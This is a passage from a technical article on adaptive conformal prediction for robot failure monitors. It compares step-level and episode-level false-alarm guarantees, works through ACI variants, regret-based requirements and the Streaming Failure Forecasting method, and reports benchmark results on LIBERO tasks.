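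ACI can behave somewhat like this if the step size is large. With γ = 1, a single alarm at level 0.05 makes alarms impossible for the next 18 steps. Even with a small step size, the error probability never converges. In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) study the direct threshold update with a constant step size on independent data from one distribution. They prove that, for any rational α, an error is certain at infinitely many steps and impossible at infinitely many others.

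An event can happen infinitely many times and still be very rare. To estimate typical behavior, suppose the data are independent and the quantiles are exactly right, so the chance of an error at step t is αₜ. As long as αₜ stays between 0 and 1, it varies around α with a long-run variance of γα(1 − α)/2. The table applies this formula with α = α₁ = 0.05.

| Step size γ | Bound on the average's deviation | Steps until the bound is one point | Standard deviation of the next step's error probability |
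|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 951/T | 95,100 | 0.5 points |
| 0.005 | 191/T | 19,100 | 1.1 points |
| 0.02 | 48.5/T | 4,850 | 2.2 points |

With γ = 0.005, the chance of an error at the next step usually lies between 3% and 7%. A larger γ makes the average error rate settle sooner, but the chance of an error then varies more from step to step.

A small step size also makes ACI slow to follow changing conditions. Gibbs and Candès analyze this trade-off for a model in which the environment moves randomly between states while the scoring and quantile functions stay fixed. The best step size by their bound is √(2δ), where δ is the average change per time step in the ideal level, the level that would make the error probability exactly α. A step size of 0.005 is therefore best when δ is 0.0000125. In the simplest case, their bound then allows the error probability to deviate from α by about 7 percentage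 points (root mean square), which is more than the 5% target.

In their experiments, ACI did better than such bounds suggest. They forecast the volatility of 12 stocks with a coverage target of 90%, measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days, and showed results for four stocks on which a fixed level clearly failed. On those four, ACI's coverage varied no more than it would if each day were covered independently with probability 90%, even for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also predicted vote totals in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. With a fixed level, coverage dropped sharply when the time zone changed, but with ACI it stayed near 90%.

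The volatility score was the forecast error divided by the predicted volatility. When Gibbs and Candès used the plain forecast error instead, ACI's coverage swung much further from 90%, although the long-run guarantee is the same for both scores.

### Errors forced up to the target

The guarantee is two-sided, so the long-run average error rate can't stay below the target either. This makes sense for forecasts, where a set that always contains the outcome is probably too wide. A monitor's operator would welcome fewer false alarms, but ACI keeps lowering the threshold until errors appear.

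Suppose the robot succeeds every time and its scores stay low. Starting from 0.05, the working level would reach 1 after 3,800 steps without an alarm, which is 19 episodes or a little over three minutes. The threshold usually drops into the range of ordinary scores before then, and alarms begin. In the long run, 5% of steps have a score above the threshold even though nothing is wrong.

An engineer can remove this effect by capping the working level at α, so that a period without alarms never lowers the threshold below its value at level α. The cap can only lower the level, so the proof's upper limit on errors still holds. With the settings above, any T consecutive steps contain at most 0.05T + 10.95 errors. The lower limit no longer holds, so the average error rate may stay below 5% forever.

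### Which errors the monitor can see

ACI can't update without knowing errₜ. Gibbs and Candès point out that their method requires the outcome at every step, whereas in many applications outcomes arrive late or in large batches.

If an error is defined as any score above the threshold, the monitor can compute errₜ immediately. But scores also exceed the threshold when the robot is failing, so the 5% then includes correct detections as well as false alarms, and a correct detection raises the threshold just as a false alarm does.

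If an error means a false alarm, errₜ is known only at the end of the episode, and is never known if the alarm stopped the robot. Counting all such alarms as false would make the threshold too high, while counting them all as correct would mean they never raise it.

### What later variants add

Several later methods try to keep the error rate near the target over shorter periods. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) run eight copies of ACI in parallel, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. Their method, DtACI, averages the copies' working levels, giving more weight to copies that have recently done well. This lets it move to larger steps after an abrupt change and back to smaller ones later.

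DtACI provably bounds the average squared distance between the working level and the ideal one over every time window of a chosen length. The bound is larger when the ideal level moves more within the window. Turning it into a statement about error probabilities requires smoothness assumptions on the scores. The bound is loose even when the ideal level does not drift. For a window of 500 steps, the leading term is then about 0.11 before constants, which corresponds to a distance of 0.33 between the two levels.

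In simulations, DtACI adapted to abrupt changes better than two competing methods but did slightly worse when conditions were stable. With constant tuning parameters, it lacks the exact long-run guarantee, and its long-run average error rate can differ slightly from α. Gibbs and Candès found this bias too small to matter in their examples.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates instead improve ACI's behavior under stable conditions by shrinking the step size over time. They prove that if scores lie between 0 and B and the step size ηₜ never increases, the average error rate after T steps is within (B + η₁) / (η_T T) of the target α on every data sequence. If the data are also independent draws from one distribution and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, such as t^(−0.6), the threshold converges to the correct quantile. For continuous scores, the error probability at each step then converges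 to α.

Convergence is slow, and the shrinking steps also slow the monitor's response to later changes. With B = 1 and ηₜ = t^(−0.6), the bound is 2/T^0.4, which reaches one percentage point after about 566,000 steps, or almost eight hours at 20 steps a second. By then, an alarm raises the threshold by only about 0.00034. If new lighting adds 0.2 to every score, the monitor needs roughly 600 alarms to raise the threshold by the same amount, compared with at least 42 at a constant step of 0.005. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their bound to steps that can grow again, so an engineer can reset the step size after noticing a shift. The average still converges if resets are rare enough and the steps don't shrink too quickly.

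Strongly adaptive methods, which come from *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023), avoid choosing one time scale. *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), a paper about a software package, describes the algorithm, which starts a new learner with a limited lifetime at every step and combines the active learners, giving more weight to those with better records. At least one learner has always started recently and so carries no outdated history. The theory bounds a quantile loss, a penalty for thresholds that are too high or too low, over every time interval. But Gui, Barber and Ma note in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) that a bound on this loss does not directly imply a bound on the error rate.

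Bastani and colleagues designed their multivalid method, MVP, to rule out the kind of cheating they describe. MVP sorts thresholds into narrow ranges, and the error rate must approach the target among the steps whose thresholds fall in each range. A monitor that alternated between infinite and minus infinite thresholds would not meet this requirement, because it would make no errors in one range and only errors in the other.

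MVP also controls the error rate within groups that the user defines in advance, and these groups may overlap. For a robot, the groups could be tasks or phases of a task, so a low error rate while reaching couldn't compensate for a high one during insertion. Each combination of group and threshold range needs enough data, because the deviation from the target error rate shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps in that combination. In the simulations by Gibbs and Candès, MVP did well under stable conditions but adapted little to shifts.

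*Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) keeps ACI's update but changes the data used to compute the quantiles. Whenever a new outcome arrives, the method recomputes earlier forecast errors with the updated model, so that they better reflect current conditions. Its prediction intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of other online methods. It needs a regression model with a fast formula for leaving out one data point, so most robot monitors couldn't use it without changes.

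### The price of a fast average

The table of step sizes showed a trade-off between a fast-settling average and steady error probabilities. Gui and colleagues prove that some of this trade-off is unavoidable for any method. They consider methods that satisfy

|(1/T) Σ errₜ − α| ≤ κT^(−β)

for every T and every data sequence, where κ is a constant and β, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the average must converge. ACI with a constant step has β = 1.

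They then compare such a method, on independent data from one distribution, with an ideal method that knows the distribution and has an error probability of exactly α at every step. They count the steps at which only one of the two methods makes an error. When both methods apply thresholds to the same score, the expected count equals the sum, over all steps, of the gap between the first method's actual error probability and α.

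Even without a long-run requirement, the count must grow at least on the order of √T in the worst case, because the distribution has to be learned from data. Split conformal prediction achieves this order when it is recalibrated at each step on all earlier scores. Under the long-run requirement, the best achievable order is T^max(1/2, β), which stays at √T for β up to 1/2 and rises to T^β for larger β. At β = 1, the count grows in proportion to T, so the average gap in error probability does not shrink to zero.

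This is because the ideal method's errors are like independent coin flips, so their total varies by chance. With α = 0.05 and 10,000 steps, the ideal method makes 500 errors on average, usually between 456 and 544. Under the same idealized conditions as in the table, ACI with γ = 0.005 usually stays within about four errors of 500. It can stay this close only by making errors less likely after a run with too many and more likely after a run with too few. When β is above 1/2, the permitted deviation in the total grows more slowly than the natural variation of the coin flips, so any method has to keep making such corrections.

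Gui and colleagues also give a method that achieves the best order. It runs split conformal prediction and keeps a tally of errors. If one more error would push the tally above its upper limit, the method uses an infinite threshold for that step. If one more non-error would take the tally below its lower limit, it forces an error. Otherwise it uses the conformal threshold unchanged. ACI with decaying steps satisfies the same kind of long-run requirement, but it adjusts its threshold after every outcome, so its count grows faster.

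| β | Best achievable order | ACI with steps proportional to t^(β − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | T^0.5 | T^0.65 |
| 0.5 | T^0.5 | T^0.75 |
| 0.7 | T^0.7 | T^0.85 |

They checked these rates in a simulated regression problem with a 10% error target, using 500 runs of 250,000 steps each. At β = 0.3, enforcing the limits on the tally added almost nothing to the count for split conformal prediction. At 0.5 and 0.7, the amount it added grew at about the predicted rates. When both methods had the same long-run guarantee, ACI's count grew faster for all three values of β, even though ACI started at the correct threshold.

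The simulation used independent data, which favors a method that learns from all past scores. Successive scores within a robot episode are not independent, and conditions may change. If scores rose and stayed high, split conformal prediction would still rely mostly on outdated data and make too many errors until the tally reached its limit. The monitor would then alternate between an outdated threshold and an infinite one. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep predictions informative under drift while still enforcing the long-run average.

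## Why is a 5% average alarm rate not a 5% chance of a false alarm per episode?

ACI limits how many steps have a score above the threshold, but one such step is enough to give an episode a false alarm. The episode false-alarm rate therefore also depends on how the alarms are distributed across episodes, which ACI's guarantee does not specify. For the first calculation, suppose that every episode succeeds and continues after an alarm.

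### From steps to episodes

Take N successful episodes of L steps each, and let Xᵢ be the number of steps in episode i at which the score exceeds the threshold. The step alarm rate a and the episode false-alarm rate e are

a = (1/(NL)) Σ Xᵢ and e = (1/N) Σ 1[Xᵢ ≥ 1],

where 1[Xᵢ ≥ 1] equals 1 if the episode has at least one such step and 0 otherwise. Because Xᵢ is a whole number between 0 and L,

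Xᵢ/L ≤ 1[Xᵢ ≥ 1] ≤ Xᵢ.

If Xᵢ is 0, all three terms are 0. If it is 1 or more, the left term is at most 1 and the right term is at least 1. Averaging over the episodes gives

a ≤ e ≤ min(1, La).

For episodes of L = 200 steps and an average alarm rate of a = 0.05, an episode has La = 10 steps above the threshold on average, so the episode false-alarm rate can be anything from 5% to 100%. One hundred episodes have 20,000 steps, of which 1,000 are above the threshold. If those 1,000 steps fill five episodes completely, 5% of episodes contain a false alarm. If ten fall in each episode, every episode contains a false alarm.

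The exact rate is La/c, where c is the average number of steps above the threshold in the episodes that have any.

| Steps above the threshold per episode with an alarm | Episode false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 5% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |

A 5% step rate gives a 5% episode rate only if the score stays above the threshold throughout every episode that contains an alarm. In practice, false alarms are usually shorter. If a clumsy grasp pushes the score above the threshold for one second, or 20 steps, and this happens at most once per episode, a 5% step rate means that half of all successful episodes contain a false alarm.

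If each step of a 200-step episode had an independent 5% chance of an alarm, only 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.0035%, of episodes would have no alarms. If the monitor computed a score only at every tenth step, or 20 times per episode, 36% of episodes would have no alarms under the same assumption. Without that assumption, the share of episodes with at least one alarm could still be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

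Successful episodes rarely all take the same time. With mean length L̄ and longest length L_max, the same argument gives

a · L̄/L_max ≤ e ≤ min(1, aL̄).

When episodes differ in length, the share of successful episodes with a false alarm can be lower than the 5% average alarm rate. Suppose 75 successes take 100 steps and 25 take 500, so the mean is 200. The 1,000 steps above the threshold can all fall in two of the long episodes, which gives an episode rate of 2%. The rate can still be as high as 100% if every episode contains at least one of those steps.

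The left half of the inequality also means that a limit on the episode false-alarm rate limits the share of steps above the threshold. When all episodes are equally long, an episode false-alarm rate of at most 5% means that at most 5% of steps in successful episodes are above the threshold. With the unequal lengths above, the limit is 12.5%, which the monitor would reach if it alarmed at every step of five long episodes.

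### Dividing the target by the number of steps

Since e is at most La, an engineer could try to guarantee a 5% episode rate by setting ACI's step target to 0.05/200 = 0.00025, or one step in 4,000. This works for false alarms. With γ = 0.005 and a starting level equal to the target, the first T steps contain at most 0.00025T + 1.05 alarms, so the first 100 episodes contain at most six alarms.

A single alarm, whether false or correct, lowers the working level from 0.00025 to −0.00475, which makes the threshold infinite. Each step without an alarm then raises the level by only 0.00000125, so it takes about 3,800 steps to get back to zero. During that time, which is 19 episodes or a little over three minutes, the monitor can't flag any failure.

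In the long run, the monitor raises one alarm per 4,000 steps, so at most one episode in 20 contains an alarm. If one episode in ten fails, the monitor can detect at most half the failures, even if its score separates failures from successes perfectly and every alarm is correct.

The adjustment also gains little over the peak-score method. Suppose the engineer calibrates with all 3,800 step scores from the 19 successes of the peg task. At a level of 0.00025, the threshold is the highest of those scores, which is the highest peak, 0.79. The peak-score method gives the same threshold for a 5% chance of a false alarm per episode. ACI starts with this threshold but stops using it after the first alarm.

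A smaller step size helps only with isolated alarms. With γ = 0.000025, one alarm lowers the level by a tenth of its value. But a failure that keeps the score above all calibration scores for 11 steps, about half a second, still pushes the level below zero, and the monitor then needs another 3,989 steps before it can raise an alarm. For any γ, it takes 3,999 steps without an alarm to offset one alarm.

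Updating the threshold directly avoids infinite thresholds but has the same imbalance. Suppose the threshold starts at 0.79 with a step size η of 0.02, and the score jumps to 0.94 during a failure and stays there. Eight alarms raise the threshold to 0.95, and the alarms stop. The threshold then takes about 32,000 silent steps, or 160 episodes, to return to 0.79. Until then, the monitor misses any failure whose scores stay below the raised threshold.

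### What ACI does during a lasting failure

A 5% step target causes a similar problem within a single episode. In the previous section's example, with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the first 20 steps after the robot drops the square consist of 11 alarms, which make the threshold infinite, and then nine silent steps. Suppose the calibration set is fixed, the robot never recovers, and every score from step 97 on is higher than any calibration score.

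After the nine silent steps, the level is back at zero, so the threshold is the highest calibration score. The current score is above it and causes another alarm, which lowers the level to −0.00475. The level takes 19 silent steps to return to zero, so the monitor raises one alarm every 20 steps for as long as the failure lasts. Of the 104 steps from step 97 to the time limit, 16 have an alarm. If the task had no time limit, the alarm rate during the failure would approach 5%, the same as the long-run rate during normal operation.

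The guarantee holds for any sequence of scores, including one in which every score indicates a failure, so the average alarm rate has to approach 5% on that sequence too. Gibbs and Candès designed the rule for forecasts, where a long run of errors means the prediction sets are too small, but for a monitor, a long run of high scores may mean the robot has failed.

The failure also affects the next episode, which starts with the level at −0.004, so the monitor can't raise an alarm for the first 16 steps. The level takes 216 steps without an alarm to return to 0.05, so the threshold is higher than usual throughout the 200-step episode. Jadhav and colleagues prevent alarm suppression within an episode by keeping the threshold fixed until the episode ends.

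### If the first alarm stops the robot

Many monitors stop the robot at the first alarm, and the operator or the fallback controller takes over. For a single failure, the silent steps after the 11th alarm therefore don't matter. But the robot never runs the steps after the stop, so the monitor has no scores for them, and it is unclear what the 5% average refers to.

If the average covers only the steps the robot actually runs, ACI pushes the alarm rate to one in every 20 of those steps. Each alarm ends an episode, so a long stream has at least as many episodes as alarms, and the average episode lasts at most 20 steps, or one second. At most one episode in ten can then reach step 200, so if the task takes 200 steps, the monitor stops the robot in at least 90% of attempts.

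The engineer could instead count the missing steps as steps without an alarm. Each episode would then contribute at most one alarm in 200 steps, or 0.5%, so the average alarm rate could never reach 5%. ACI would respond by lowering the threshold until every episode stopped at its first step. The proof of long-run coverage would no longer apply, because it assumes that an error is certain once the level exceeds 1, and steps that never ran can't produce errors.

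Capping the level at α, as described in the previous section, stops the method from pushing the alarm rate up. The guarantee is then only an upper limit of 0.05T + 10.95 alarms in any T steps the robot runs. This limit would still hold if the robot stopped once a second.

### Alarms on a timer

A monitor can satisfy the average guarantee without using any data from the robot, like the "cheating" one in the previous section that raises an alarm at every twentieth step. After T steps, its average error rate is within 0.95/T of 5%, whatever the scores are. This is about 200 times tighter than the bound of 191/T for ACI with γ = 0.005. Every 200-step episode contains ten alarms, whether or not the robot fails, so the episode false-alarm rate and the detection rate are both 100%.

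The timer could instead be silent for 19 episodes and raise an alarm at every step of the twentieth. Its average error rate is within 190/T of 5%, which still satisfies ACI's bound. Its episode false-alarm rate is 5%, and its detection rate is also 5% if failures are unrelated to the timer. Both timers satisfy the average guarantee, although the first has twenty times the episode false-alarm rate of the second.

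Bastani and colleagues raised this criticism of average coverage in 2022, a year after the original ACI paper, and later work on online conformal prediction often repeats it. Gibbs and Candès call the criticism natural in their 2023 paper. They accept that ACI's level might swing between far too low and far too high, so that its coverage looks good only because the errors cancel out, but they report evidence that their newer method, DtACI, doesn't do this.

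Researchers still use the average because stronger guarantees need stronger assumptions. If an adversary can choose each outcome after seeing the prediction set, it can choose one outside the set unless the set contains every possible outcome. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) concludes that the usual guarantee for a single prediction is impossible in its online setting and aims instead for average coverage over time.

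An average also lets later correct results offset earlier errors, which may not help the person affected by an error. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes this point about document retrieval, where a long-run guarantee could permit an omission before there are resources to correct it. Similarly, one false alarm followed by 19 steps without one gives ACI a 5% average, even if the false alarm has already stopped the robot.

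### Stronger requirements from the literature

Bastani and colleagues respond by requiring the right error rate among steps with similar thresholds, which rules out both timers. Another approach is to add a requirement on regret. Regret is the method's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed threshold, chosen with hindsight. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* uses the quantile loss, which for a threshold q and a score s is

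max{(1 − α)(s − q), α(q − s)}.

With α = 0.05, a threshold that is too low incurs 19 times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. Suppose every score is 0.5, and the first timer uses a threshold of 1 for silent steps and 0 for alarms. Its loss is 0.025 on a silent step and 0.475 on an alarm, which averages 0.0475 per step. A fixed threshold of 0.5 has zero loss. The timer's regret therefore grows in proportion to T, whereas ACI's regret grows only like √T if the step size suits the length of the stream.

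Low regret does not guarantee long-run coverage either. In *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) discuss a known counterexample in which every score is the same number S and the threshold at step t is S + 1/√t. The threshold approaches S, so regret grows slowly, but the score never exceeds the threshold, so the error rate stays at zero. They prove that low linearized regret, a stronger condition, does imply long-run coverage.

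Their experiments also show that average coverage can hide infinitely wide intervals and long runs of errors. They compared methods for predicting the American Express share price, with a coverage target of 95%. DtACI covered 95.6% of days, but its intervals were infinitely wide on at least 10% of days. An older betting-based method covered 92.0% and at one point made 15 errors in a row. Their own method, UP-OCP, covered 93.2%, and its longest run of errors was four. Liu and colleagues call coverage alone "a meaningless metric" and also report the size of the prediction sets. For a monitor, an infinite interval corresponds to a step at which it can't raise an alarm.

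*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) defines regret as the sum, over all steps, of the expected gap between α and the actual chance of an error given everything that has happened so far. Gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, so a timer with the right average alarm rate still accumulates regret. The first timer has a gap of 0.05 at each silent step and 0.95 at each alarm, so its regret is 0.095T. The paper proves that a method can have exactly the right average coverage and still have a regret of at least αT. However, if regret grows more slowly than T, the average coverage must approach its target.

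They also give a low-regret method, DriftOCP. It keeps a threshold fixed for a block of steps, and each block can be up to three times as long as the one before. If the number of errors in any recent stretch of the block is too far from the expected number, the method restarts with short blocks. With N abrupt changes in the data, its regret is of order √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors, and no method that sets thresholds from past scores can do better in the worst case. The constants in the theorem are large, though. If no change has occurred by step 9,841, when the ninth block begins, the test would need roughly 6,750 errors in a row to detect a later change, so a practical monitor would need a more sensitive test. The theory also assumes independent data, but successive steps of an episode are not independent.

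Even a method with zero regret in this sense would not give a 5% chance of a false alarm per episode if t counts steps. If the chance of an error is exactly 5% at every step, whatever has happened before, then the errors are independent, like those of the ideal method that Gui and colleagues use for comparison. A monitor with such errors would raise a false alarm in 99.9965% of successful 200-step episodes. The stronger requirements make each threshold more informative about the next step, but they limit the chance of a false alarm per episode only if each t stands for a whole episode.

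### The per-episode bound after a change in conditions

The per-episode guarantee doesn't imply long-run average coverage either, because it holds only under some assumption about the data. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) assumes exchangeability, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) assumes independent draws from one distribution.

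For example, suppose that successful episodes always peak below 0.8 during calibration, so the threshold is also below 0.8 and the 5% bound is valid. If a new camera then makes every successful episode peak at 0.9, all of them contain a false alarm. The episode false-alarm rate is 100% and stays there while the threshold is unchanged. The earlier bound of α + d for a shift of size d allows this, because the peak scores before and after the change don't overlap and d is 1. For long deployments, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* suggests adaptive calibration or refitting.

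Recalibrating after every episode may not help. Suppose a gripper wears down steadily, and each successful episode has a slightly higher peak score than the last. If the engineer resets the threshold after each success using all earlier peaks, the threshold can't exceed the highest of them. The next success has a higher peak, so every success contains a false alarm. This is an extreme case of a problem that Gui and colleagues point out with split conformal prediction, which can violate a long-run coverage requirement on some data sequences even when it uses all past scores.

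The two guarantees differ even when conditions never change. With a fixed threshold, the long-run share of successful episodes with a false alarm approaches the monitor's false-alarm rate R, which depends on the calibration set and equals 5% only by coincidence.

With the worn gripper, ACI would bring the long-run average to 5% if it treated each episode as one step and used the peak scores. Each new peak is higher than all earlier ones, as the scores were during the lasting failure, so the alarms follow the same pattern. There are false alarms in 11 episodes, none in the next nine, and then a false alarm in one of every 20 episodes. In the other 19, the threshold is infinite, so the monitor would miss any failure.

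## Can the threshold adapt from one episode to the next instead?

If each t stands for a whole episode, ACI's long-run average becomes an episode false-alarm rate. Jadhav and colleagues use this idea in Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF), a monitor that keeps learning while the robot is in use. The threshold stays fixed during an episode. Afterwards, the monitor receives one label, success or failure, and updates the threshold only if the label is success.

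### The update and its bound

Let τ be the threshold and M the peak score of a successful episode, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. After each success, SFF sets

τ ← τ + η(1[M > τ] − α),

where 1[M > τ] is 1 if the episode contained a false alarm and 0 otherwise. Jadhav and colleagues use α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, so a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without one lowers it by 0.005. A failure leaves the threshold unchanged, whether or not the monitor caught it.

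The proof is the ACI proof with successes in place of steps. No clipped score can exceed a threshold of 1 or more, and every clipped score exceeds a threshold below 0, so a threshold that starts between 0 and 1 stays between −ηα and 1 + η(1 − α), a range of width 1 + η. With F false alarms in the first N successes, the updates add up to

τ_{N+1} − τ₁ = η(F − αN).

The left side is at most 1 + η in size, so

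|F/N − α| ≤ (1 + η) / (ηN).

For η = 0.05, the right side is 21/N. It is 21 percentage points after 100 successes and falls to one point after 2,100.

Taking the starting threshold into account gives a tighter limit on excess false alarms. With the 19 peak scores from the peg task and α = 0.1, split conformal prediction sets the starting threshold to the 18th smallest peak, 0.72. The threshold can't rise above 1.045, so the first N successes contain at most 0.1N + 6.5 false alarms, which means no more than 11 in the first 50.

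Unlike step-level ACI, SFF targets the episode false-alarm rate itself, so an episode's length and the clustering of its alarms don't matter.

Moving the threshold directly also helps with the steadily wearing gripper, which quantile-based ACI could handle only with infinite thresholds. Suppose the peaks rise by 0.001 per success. SFF's threshold has to rise at the same average rate, which requires a false-alarm rate of 0.1 + 0.001/0.05 = 0.12, or 12%. The threshold never gets more than 0.045 above the current peak, so the monitor can still flag a failure whose score is clearly higher than that peak.

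The bound applies to the average over past successes, not to the chance of a false alarm in the next one. Only the first threshold comes from split conformal prediction, so only the first new success has a per-episode guarantee. In the peg task, ten successes without an alarm lower the threshold from 0.72 to 0.67. Three of the 19 calibration peaks lie above 0.67, compared with one above 0.72, so the next success is more likely to contain a false alarm.

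There is also no useful bound for each condition. Any N consecutive successes can contain up to 0.1N + 21 false alarms. If the lighting changes and 36 successes follow, 24 of them could contain a false alarm, and fewer false alarms before or after could still bring the average to 10%.

### A score that changes between episodes

SFF also changes the score. Before deployment, Jadhav and colleagues train a small network on the policy's internal activations to predict whether an episode will fail. After each episode during deployment, they refit only the network's final linear layer, using least squares on the outcomes so far. A penalty keeps the new weights near the original ones while there are few outcomes.

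Refitting the score breaks the exchangeability that a per-episode proof needs, because the calibration peaks were computed with the old score. The 21/N bound still holds because it applies to any scores between 0 and 1.

The team measures the score's quality by the chance that a failing episode peaks higher than a successful episode of the same task. A score with no information gets 0.5. As in *SAFE*, they compare peaks only up to the length of the task's shortest recorded episode.

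### Tests under changing conditions

Jadhav and colleagues tested SFF on recorded episodes of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, in the LIBERO robot simulator. They arranged the episodes into streams that each begin with 200 episodes under the original conditions, of which 140 train the score and 60 set the first threshold. Blocks of 60 episodes follow, each under one condition, such as dimmer light, recolored objects, a moved camera or a worn gripper. The monitor receives no signal when the condition changes. For most of the harmful changes, the team chose the strength that brought the failure rate closest to 40%. They designed SFF on one suite of tasks and then tested it once on each of five others, though three of those reuse the tasks from the design suite.

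With a target of 10%, SFF's episode false-alarm rate was 8.2–8.9% across suites, compared with 8.2–23.2% for the fixed band from *SAFE*. SFF's rates were closer to the target than its bound requires. For example, if 60% of episodes succeed in a stream with seven blocks after the warm-up (420 episodes), there are 252 successes, and the bound allows any rate between 1.7% and 18.3%.

A long-run average can hide a burst of false alarms just after a change, so the team also looked at the first 20 episodes of each new condition. The table compares SFF with a monitor that uses the same threshold rule but never refits its score. For detection, an alarm counts if it comes at any time before the episode ends.

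| Test suite | False alarms, score frozen | False alarms, SFF | Detection, score frozen | Detection, SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 9.5% | 9.9% | 63.6% | 78.7% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 10.8% | 10.3% | 61.6% | 87.1% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 10.5% | 10.5% | 91.8% | 94.5% |
| Spatial, new seeds | 10.8% | 11.7% | 44.0% | 89.6% |
| Spatial, own policy | 12.1% | 10.8% | 70.4% | 95.4% |

The false-alarm rates are nearly the same because the threshold rule controls them for either score. The detection rates differ a lot, but they probably overstate the benefit of refitting, because SFF's last layer can put weight directly on elapsed time and every failure in simulation runs to the time limit. On the original LIBERO-Spatial tasks, a score that measured only elapsed time would flag every failure with a false-alarm rate of 10.1%. Alarms raised before the task's shortest success are better evidence. On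 LIBERO-10, SFF raised such an alarm in 48% of failing episodes, and the frozen score did in 39%. The chance of ranking a failure above a success on that suite rose from 0.707 with the frozen score to 0.736 with SFF, and it also rose on three of the other four suites.

SFF did badly when the light and the objects changed together, with a false-alarm rate of 19–37%. Jadhav and colleagues point to the large number of failures as the reason. On two suites, 77–78% of episodes failed under this combination, which leaves about 13 successes in a block of 60. If the threshold needs to rise by 0.1 during those 13 successes, the formula for the sum of the updates gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1 + 0.1/(0.05 × 13), or 25%. The frozen score had a lower rate, 14–28%. A likely reason is that many failures in a row push the refitted scores up for all episodes, while the threshold can move only after a success.

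### Why failures must not move the threshold

On the design suite, Jadhav and colleagues also tried updating the threshold after every episode instead of only after successes. The false-alarm rate fell from 8.2% to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29.4% of failures, down from 94.1%.

Updating the threshold after every episode drives the share of all episodes with an alarm to 10%, and correct detections use up most of that share. If a third of episodes fail, a monitor that flags 10% of episodes can catch at most 30% of the failures, even if it raises no false alarms. The measured alarm rates fit this explanation, since they average to 10% of all episodes if about 33% of episodes fail, and failure rates on this suite ranged from 17% to 78% across conditions.

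A threshold that updates only after successful episodes takes longer to recover when it is too high. Suppose the threshold has reached 1.04. It needs nine successes to fall below 1, and until then the monitor can't raise an alarm. When 78% of episodes fail, nine successes take about 41 episodes on average, including about 32 failures that the monitor can't flag.

None of these false-alarm results come from real robots. For its real-robot test, the team replayed 434 recorded runs of four vision-language-action models, with a switch of task or policy version partway through each stream. Five calibration runs per stream were too few for a 10% threshold, so the team set the alarm target at 50% and reported only how well the scores ranked failures. After a switch, this ranking measure averaged 0.536 for the frozen score, close to chance, and 0.656 for SFF. Before the switch, on the task both scores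 were trained for, SFF did worse than the frozen score (0.56 against 0.62).

### When an alarm hides its own outcome

SFF needs a correct label after every episode, but no such label is available when an alarm stops the robot. If every alarm stops the robot, successes are observed only in episodes without an alarm, and each one lowers the threshold. In the peg task, 68 such successes lower the threshold from 0.72 to 0.38, the lowest of the calibration peaks. The monitor then stops nearly every attempt that would have succeeded. Because few episodes now run to success, the threshold barely moves, and the log contains no confirmed false alarm.

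One remedy is to let some episodes continue after an alarm. Jadhav and colleagues tried this for the score. At the first alarm, a simulated coin toss decided whether the episode continued, and the score received no outcome from the episodes that stopped. In one version, the outcomes of continued episodes counted double to make up for the missing ones. The ranking measure changed by −0.019 to +0.002 with double counting and by −0.004 to +0.006 without it. However, the threshold still received every true outcome, so the test doesn't show how missing outcomes would affect false alarms.

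The same correction could work for the threshold. Suppose each episode continues after its first alarm with probability p, independently of everything else, and each confirmed false alarm raises the threshold by η(1 − α)/p rather than η(1 − α). The expected change per success is then the same as if the monitor received every outcome. Here "success" includes stopped episodes that would have succeeded. The threshold can't exceed 1 + η(1 − α)/p, so the expected false-alarm rate over N successes differs from α by at most

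(1 + ηα + η(1 − α)/p) / (ηN).

For p = 1/2 and the settings above, this is 21.9/N, hardly worse than with full information. But the robot also continues through half of the failures the monitor catches. An operator could accept that if a failure only wastes time, but not if it could injure someone.

Late, missing and wrong labels cause milder problems. When outcomes reached the score five episodes late, the ranking measure fell by at most 0.008 in simulation and by 0.021 on the real runs. Leaving out half the outcomes reduced it by at most 0.022 in simulation and by 0.060 on the real runs, which provided far fewer outcomes to learn from. Flipping a fifth of the labels reduced it everywhere, by up to 0.038.

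In these tests too, the threshold received the true outcomes. If its updates also came five episodes late, up to five more false alarms could raise it after it had passed 1, and the bound would grow from 21/N to 26/N. Wrong labels would do more damage. Suppose 40% of episodes fail and a fifth of all labels are wrong at random. Then 48% of episodes are successes labeled correctly, and 8% are failures labeled as successes. SFF would bring the alarm rate among this 56% to one in ten, or 5.6% of all episodes. Even if all of those alarms were for real failures, they would catch only 70% of the 8% that were mislabeled. Because the labels are wrong at random, the detection rate for all failures couldn't stay above 70% either.

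### Adapting within an episode and calibrating across episodes

SFF gives up the per-episode guarantee to follow changes between episodes. Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia (2024), in *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories*, keep that guarantee and use ACI inside each episode. Their problem is forecasting paths, such as those of pedestrians, when some are much harder to predict than others. Their method, CAFHT, builds a band around a path one step at a time:

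1. Train a forecaster on one set of paths and keep another set for calibration.
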